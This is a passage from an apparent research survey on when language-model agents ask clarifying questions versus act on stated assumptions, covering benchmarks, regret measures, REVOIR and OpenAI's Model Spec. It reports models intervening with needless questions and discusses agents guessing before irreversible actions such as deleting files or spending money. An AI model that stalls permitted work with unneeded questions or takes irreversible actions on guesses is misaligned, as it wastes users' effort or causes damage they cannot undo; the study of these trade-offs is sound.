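The third prompt may have worked best because writing out an acceptable action for each possibility is the first step of the shared-action rule. Spelling out the fields also helped, even though it added no facts about the task. The effect was largest on another set of 540 pairs, whose members were alike in features such as the number of acceptable actions under each possibility. On that set, GPT-6 Astra's score on preference pairs rose from 43.9% to 97.8%.

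Changing the answer format moved the errors in both directions, though it should hardly have mattered if the models simply had a fixed tendency to ask too much. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse on requirement pairs when the fields were spelled out. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to pick from four candidate answers instead of writing its own, its unnecessary interventions rose from 89 to 174 on 540 tasks that called for action.

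Spelling out the fields and adding a neutral instruction did not fully remove GPT-6 Astra's bias towards intervening. It still intervened unnecessarily on 52 of 540 tasks and failed to intervene on 4 of another 540. A reminder that questions were available reduced the unnecessary interventions slightly, to 48. The errors therefore seem to have several sources, including this bias, and a prompt can prevent many of the errors.

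### Facts that leave the plan unchanged

In that benchmark, the model is told what is missing and only has to judge whether it matters. In real work, an agent often has to work out for itself what is missing. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test this in *From Questions to Decisions* with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. They simulate an operator who knows facts that aren't in the agent's records, and they modelled the operator's way of answering on 79 sessions with real people.

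They measure how much each fact matters by its regret:

Δ = min over plans *x* of max{ℓ(*x*, without the fact), ℓ(*x*, with the fact)}

Here ℓ is a plan's loss. It is 1 if the plan is impossible to carry out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. The formula compares each plan's loss when the fact holds with its loss when it doesn't, and selects the plan for which the larger of the two is smallest. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero, as the shared-action rule requires.

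Regret also distinguishes facts that change only the result from facts that also change the decision. In a candy-blending task, the prices of glucose syrup and maltose have changed since the records were made, and both changes lower the best possible profit. The new glucose price doesn't change the best recipe, so its regret is zero once the agent knows the other facts. The new maltose price does change it, and its regret is 0.093. If the user had asked for a profit forecast instead of a recipe, the glucose price would matter too.

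Tang and colleagues pair facts that change the plan with "twins", facts of the same form that change nothing. In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, which affects the routes, and vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which doesn't. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins before submitting their first plan. On the larger tasks, they learned at least as many twins as relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the models, submitted a first plan that was impossible to carry out on 58% of the tasks. When it received all the facts at the start, its average loss was only 0.03.

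These models missed information they needed, but GPT-6 Astra rarely did when the prompt pointed to the gap. A model can therefore ask unnecessary questions in one setting and fail to ask the right one in another.

Whether a fact matters can also depend on what else the agent knows. The regret for a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride is zero by itself but 0.141 once the other facts are known. For vehicle 1's return time, it falls from 0.353 to 0.007. The strict rule would still call for a question about the return time, but with a penalty of 0.1 per question, it wouldn't be worth asking. Li and colleagues avoid such interactions by leaving only one thing open in each task.

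### Indifference and unstated preferences

An action can also satisfy every reading because the user has no preference among them. Someone who asks a colleague for a pen will usually take any pen, but someone who asks for a shirt without giving a size almost certainly needs a particular size, even though they didn't state it.

The apartment tasks rule out indifference by specifying in the prompt that an unspecified order "is missing information, not a tie". When the model acts without asking Resident 1 to compare Apartments 1 and 3, it has worked out from the request alone that either preference leads to the same choice, rather than assuming that Resident 1 has no preference. By contrast, the request may not reveal whether somebody would be happy with any pen.

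In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has models judge whether one action would satisfy every reading. Before each action, the model rates how incomplete the request is, where 0 means the request specifies everything, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The prompt tells the model to consider whether "a real user [would] genuinely be satisfied with ANY valid option". If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask for clarification. It rates its confidence in its action separately, since low confidence may only mean that the task is hard.

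Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop and a text-based household. Half the tasks had details removed, such as a product's color or where to put a mug, and asking about a missing detail revealed the full request. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the published results. F1 here measures how well a model's questions singled out the altered tasks.

| Method | Shop, F1 | Household, F1 |
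|---|---|---|
| One confidence rating | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence rating, kept in the model's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The separate rating clearly beat the alternatives, but a model that asked about every task would score about 0.67. In the shop, only GLM-4.7 scored higher, at 0.76. The average model there chose correctly between asking and acting 49% of the time, no better than chance. In the household, the average was 68%.

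The extra ratings may also have made the models slightly worse at the tasks. Across these two tests and three ordinary ones, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with one confidence rating to 27.0% with the separate rating. Matsnev attributes the drop to models using their reasoning to judge whether the request was complete.

These scores can't show whether the models recognized indifference, because the labels record only whether Matsnev removed a detail. If a model assumes that a user who wants "a mug somewhere" would accept any place and acts without asking, the test counts this as a missed question, even though the model may be right about how people use such words. The unaltered requests could have the opposite problem if they leave open a choice that a real shopper would care about. Testing for indifference would require asking people which results they would accept.

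### Matched pairs as training episodes

Existing training methods almost teach this distinction. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng give a model a 0.3 bonus or penalty for asking, depending on whether a dataset labels the question as ambiguous. Suppose a table gives the same figure for 2018 and 2019, and the user doesn't say which year they mean. If the dataset labels the question as ambiguous, a model that asks scores 0.6 higher than one that doesn't, although the answer is the same for both years. A second part of the reward measures how much the reply helps a reference model predict the right answer. Here it would be close to zero, so it wouldn't cancel the bonus.

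In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) train a model on pairs of questions about photographs. For example, one version asks whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year, which the model can't tell without the location because the seasons differ between hemispheres. The other version includes the location, so the model doesn't need to ask for it. The model can therefore learn to answer when nothing is missing, but not when the missing fact wouldn't change the answer.

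Their reward for the wording of a question adds 0.5 if the reply changes the model's answer and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. This discourages pointless questions, but it also penalizes a useful question whenever the reply confirms the model's first guess. If that guess is right 70% of the time, this part of the reward averages 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.06.

Matched pairs of episodes could teach the model more directly, though none of these studies has tried the design proposed here. In one episode, the request omits how Resident 1 ranks Apartments 1 and 3, and in the other, how Resident 1 ranks Apartments 1 and 2. A program checks the model's choice under both possible rankings and averages the results, so a lucky guess can't earn full reward. It then subtracts a penalty for each question the model asks. The table assumes that both rankings are equally likely and that the model uses the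 reply correctly.

| Policy | Harmless gap | Gap that matters | Average, question cost 0.1 | Average, question cost 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always asks | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Asks only when it matters | 1 | 1 − *c* | 0.95 | 0.875 |

With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, selective asking earns only 0.05 more than always asking. A penalty of 0.25 gives selective asking its largest lead over both simpler policies, 0.125. The reward works without ambiguity labels, because the penalty for asking about a harmless gap exceeds the gain. A model that asks while more than one candidate remains, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy's training produced, would do no better than one that always asks.

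The main uncertainty is whether the lesson would carry over to ordinary requests. The apartment tasks list every ranking and objective, and a solver can find the acceptable actions. A person who asks for a report or a change to a program doesn't list the possible readings, so the model would have to imagine them and judge which actions satisfy each one. An experiment would need to test the trained model on such requests and compare it with a model trained on ambiguous and complete requests, and with an untrained model given the evidence prompt, since that prompt alone brought GPT-6 Astra to 95.2% of pairs.

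## Acting on a stated assumption and taking corrections

When the readings of a request call for different actions, a model can still act without asking if the user can correct it afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give the example of a user who wants to know who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. GPT-5.4-mini answered that Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film. A user who meant the 1994 remake can tell from the year that the answer is about a different film, and can correct the model in a few words.

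By including the year, the model states which reading it assumed. Most training tasks can't reward the model for doing so, because the episode ends as soon as the model answers.

### When a correction costs less than a question

In the earlier Louisville question, there is a 70% chance that the user means the men's team, and asking a clarifying question has a penalty of 0.1. Suppose that a correction has a higher penalty of 0.15, because the user has to read a wrong answer and explain what was wrong with it. If the model names the men's team and gives its count, 30% of users correct it and then get the women's count. Acting first therefore has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, while asking has a penalty of 0.1 for every user.

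If *k* is the cost of a correction, acting first is better than asking when

(1 − *p*) × *k* < *c*.

With these penalties, acting first is better than asking whenever the likeliest reading has a probability above one third. If there are two readings, the likelier one always has a probability of at least one half, so the model should never ask. If there are four equally likely readings, acting first has an expected penalty of 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, and asking is slightly better.

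This changes if the user can't undo the action. If a wrong action loses 1, acting first loses 0.3 on average, so the model should ask. Many actions can be only partly undone, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation fee. If a wrong action requires a correction and also does lasting damage *d*, the total loss is *k* + *d*. In this example, the model should ask once *d* is above about 0.18.

The user also has to notice the mistake. Someone who gets only a number can't easily tell which team's championships it counts. Suppose users notice a wrong number half the time, and otherwise leave with the wrong answer and lose 1. Giving the men's count without naming the team then has an expected loss of 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1725, so asking is better. If the model names the team and every user who meant the other one notices, the expected loss falls back to 0.045, and answering first is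 again better than asking.

### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a method that makes this comparison while the model is in use. Berant and colleagues trained a model to follow stated prices for questions and words, but REVOIR needs no training. It treats the conversation as a game in which the user and the assistant share a reward and only the user knows the hidden intent. On trivia questions, each turn works as follows:

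1. The model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, are its belief.
2. It writes five possible questions and estimates the value of each from the replies it imagines users with each intent giving.
3. It drafts an answer to give now, and imagines how a user with each intent would correct it and how good the next answer would be.
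4. It asks the best question if that has a higher value than acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

The two values are

value of acting = expected reward now + chance of a correction × (expected reward after the correction − cost of the correction)

value of asking = expected value of acting after the reply − cost of the question and reply.

In the Louisville example, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.955 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the conversation ends when the model answers, no correction is possible, so acting is worth only 0.7 and the model should ask.

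To save computation, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the weight of the most likely hypothesis, regardless of what the answer contains. This works for a single guess but overvalues a list of answers. A user who receives both counts has nothing to correct, yet the formula would still add 0.3 × 0.85 to a reward of 1, for a total of 1.255. This error biases REVOIR toward acting too early. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

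### Trivia with and without corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions from the same source as AmbigQA. Each question has several conditions that describe what a user might mean, and the simulated user has one of them in mind. In one version, the model's first answer ends the episode. In the other, the user either accepts the answer, which ends the episode, or writes a one-sentence correction that clarifies the question without giving away the answer. A language model grades the final answer from 0 to 1.

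The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Messages within the word limits carry no penalty, and the limits range from 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user to 400 and 200. ReAct is a common way to run an agent, in which the model reasons in words before each action. The information-gain method works like REVOIR but scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the intent.

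| Method | Score, first answer ends it | Questions | Score, user ends it | Questions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.80 | 0.568 | 4.45 | 0.64 |
| Information gain, largest limits | 0.536 | 9.06 | 0.556 | 8.53 | 1.67 |
| REVOIR, smallest limits | 0.537 | 1.94 | 0.564 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| REVOIR, largest limits | 0.553 | 5.57 | 0.562 | 2.58 | 1.27 |

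REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it. Except at the smallest word limits, its questions and corrections together also came to less than its questions alone had before. For every other method that asked questions, the total rose. Letting users correct answers therefore saved them effort only when the model took that option into account.

The scores differ much less. A model that was shown the right answer and reworded it scored only 0.619, so clarification could add at most about 0.12 to the score of a direct answer. With the smallest limits and a user who could correct it, REVOIR gained 0.07 from about 2.2 questions and corrections, or roughly 0.03 for each. A direct answer would be better for a user who thinks that gain is too small to justify the burden of each question or correction.

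REVOIR had a clearer advantage with GPT-5.4-mini. It gave better answers than ReAct in both versions, and the best answers of any method when the user could correct it. The ReAct agents asked fewer questions as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, and very few above the low setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

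When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was allowed more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers outscored every interactive method because they often covered several readings. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The grader doesn't penalize length, so this test favors answers that cover several readings over answers that state one assumption.

REVOIR also uses far more computation than an ordinary agent. With Llama-3.1-8B, it processed between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct.

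### Mistakes that people let pass

To check the simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people and the simulated user agreed on 72 of 89 conversations. But people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Most of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

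Real users would probably miss some of the mistakes that the simulated user corrects, so acting first is probably riskier than it appears in the test. In the Louisville example, with a correction penalty of 0.15, asking is better once users miss more than about 22% of wrong answers. However, the annotators were reading about someone else's intent, and people may pay closer attention to an answer they need themselves.

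Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a less cooperative user, who dismissed one clarification request in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept most of its advantage, even though its model of the user didn't include this behavior.

### Household preferences

The other test, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks in a simulated household. A user might ask for an omelet without mentioning that they use non-dairy milk or want their drink served first. The agent's score is the share of these hidden preferences it satisfies.

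REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions.

These episodes don't allow corrections, and REVOIR asked all its questions before it started to cook. The results therefore support its way of choosing questions but aren't evidence that acting first works for physical tasks. Some kitchen mistakes are easy to correct, such as serving the food before the drink, but once the agent has poured ordinary milk into the eggs, the omelet has to be made again.

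### Research reports built on an assumption

A correction also burdens the user more when the agent does a lot of work before showing them anything. Suppose the user loses 0.5 from a wrong research report, because they have to read it and wait for another, and 0.1 from being asked a question. Acting on a guess that is 70% likely to be right loses them 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average, so asking is better.

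*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied what research agents do with vague requests. It started from the logs of three junior researchers who had used such an agent for two weeks, checking each report and rewriting their query if the report fell short. In 176 of 203 cases, the last query contained information missing from the first, usually about the scope of the question, a technical term, or a preference about the answer. The researchers were in effect correcting the agent, but they had to write each correction as a new query because the agent couldn't continue a conversation.

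Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in queries from three benchmarks and gave them to three agents without warning that anything might be missing. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. The table covers the vaguest versions, with all three kinds of detail removed where present. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a report met the needs expressed in the complete query.

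| Agent and benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice | Score, complete query | Score, vague query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| DR Tulu, ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools, ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
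| GPT-5.4 with tools, ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools, DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Tongyi, ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Tongyi, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Tongyi, DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The agents usually didn't notice that a query was missing information. When they did, they stated an assumption more often than they asked for clarification, except for GPT-5.4 on ResearchQA. Vague queries lowered scores by a quarter to two thirds, but the cited documents supported the reports' claims about as often as before. A user could therefore receive a well-sourced report on the wrong question. When a query about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs,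 and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

In three of the four kinds of vague query, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed a gap. This doesn't mean that stating the assumption did harm, because the two groups of agents may have faced different gaps. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook mild gaps that they can fill with a plausible guess, and recognize a gap when they are less certain what the user wants. A fairer comparison would give users the same report with and without the stated assumption, and let them respond to it.

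The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. One query asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, and the vague version called it only "a fungus." DR Tulu wrote that it was interpreting trapping nets in two kinds of system, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who saw that sentence at the top could have stopped reading and named the species. The grader compared the report with the complete query, so the score could not reflect this benefit.

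For work of this length, the agent could state its assumption before it begins. The user could then check a short sentence, and correcting a wrong assumption would take little more effort than answering a question.

### OpenAI's guidance on when to assume

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), its guidance on model behavior, tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to look for the missing information in the context or with its tools before asking the user. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the model should typically "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what information would help. OpenAI adds that a trivial question may work better as an assumption that the user can correct.

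For example, if a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counts it as a violation to ask whether the user means New York or Minnesota.

OpenAI's guidance is the reverse when a user asks who is on the Giants' roster. The model should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Japanese baseball team, unless its memory shows that this user is a San Francisco fan. Without such context, giving the San Francisco roster is a violation even though the rejected answer names the team, so stating the assumed reading doesn't make every guess acceptable.

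The inequality for acting first may explain the difference. If the three teams are equally likely, the expected loss from a guess is 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.1, the same as the loss from a question. The loss from a long roster for the wrong team is probably more than 0.15, which would favor asking. Knowing that the user supports San Francisco makes one reading much more likely, so the model can answer. In the Rochester example, OpenAI seems to treat New York as the likely reading, though it doesn't give probabilities for either case.

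A model can also state an assumption when it can't ask a question. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a model to translate Python code and return only valid JavaScript. The sample response begins with a comment saying that the code is for Node.js, one of the environments that run JavaScript. Because the assumption is in a comment, the developer can see it and the output is still valid JavaScript.

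OpenAI is more cautious about actions with lasting effects. If a user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails, the model should offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead, since the user might be unable to undo a deletion. When booking a business trip, the model should first set out its plan, including its assumptions that the user prefers non-stop flights and will spend up to $4,000, so that the user can correct it before the model spends any money.

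OpenAI warns that people asked to confirm trivial actions could get into the habit of approving everything and then miss more of the mistakes that matter.

OpenAI has revised the document twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this guidance, but they don't describe a few small changes in the August revision. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 version that its models don't yet fully follow the document. In the research study, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of noticing the gap in 55% to 74% of the vaguest queries, and a model can't weigh making an assumption against asking a question if it doesn't notice that it is assuming something.

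### An episode that rewards a stated assumption

A strict hidden-intent grader checks only the count, so the model gets no extra reward for naming the team, and a wrong guess scores 0 even if the user could have corrected it immediately. If each word reduces the reward, naming the team lowers it slightly, so training would teach the model to leave the name out.

The table compares three kinds of episode, using the penalties from the Louisville example and a penalty of 0.01 for naming the team. It assumes that every user notices a wrong team if the model names it, and that one correction is enough.

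| Episode | Count alone | Named team and count | Question, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at the first answer, or the action can't be undone | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| User corrects every mistake | 0.955 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| User misses half the mistakes when the team isn't named | 0.83 | 0.945 | 0.90 |

Letting the simulated user correct the model is enough to favor acting over asking, but not to favor stating the assumption. If the simulated user catches every mistake, the model can give a number without explanation and wait for an objection, so naming the team it assumed only adds words. Stating the assumption earns the most reward when the simulated user judges the answer as a real person would, from what the response contains. The simulated user therefore has to know what it meant without knowing the right answer. CondAmbigQA comes close to this, because its prompt for accepting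 or rejecting an answer gives the simulated user its intended condition but not the reference answer.

The episode also needs a second attempt after the correction, and a reward that counts both the final answer and the effort taken to reach it. That effort has to be weighted realistically. If a correction is penalized less than a question, the model earns more by acting first, however unlikely its guess is to be right, and never has a reason to ask.

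Some episodes must include actions that the user can't undo, with a loss that stays in the reward even if the user objects. A model trained only on trivia, where a wrong guess adds only one more message, could keep guessing in tasks where it deletes files or spends money. Training on both reversible and irreversible actions, with the same uncertainty about what the user means, would give it a reason to check whether a mistake can be undone before it acts.
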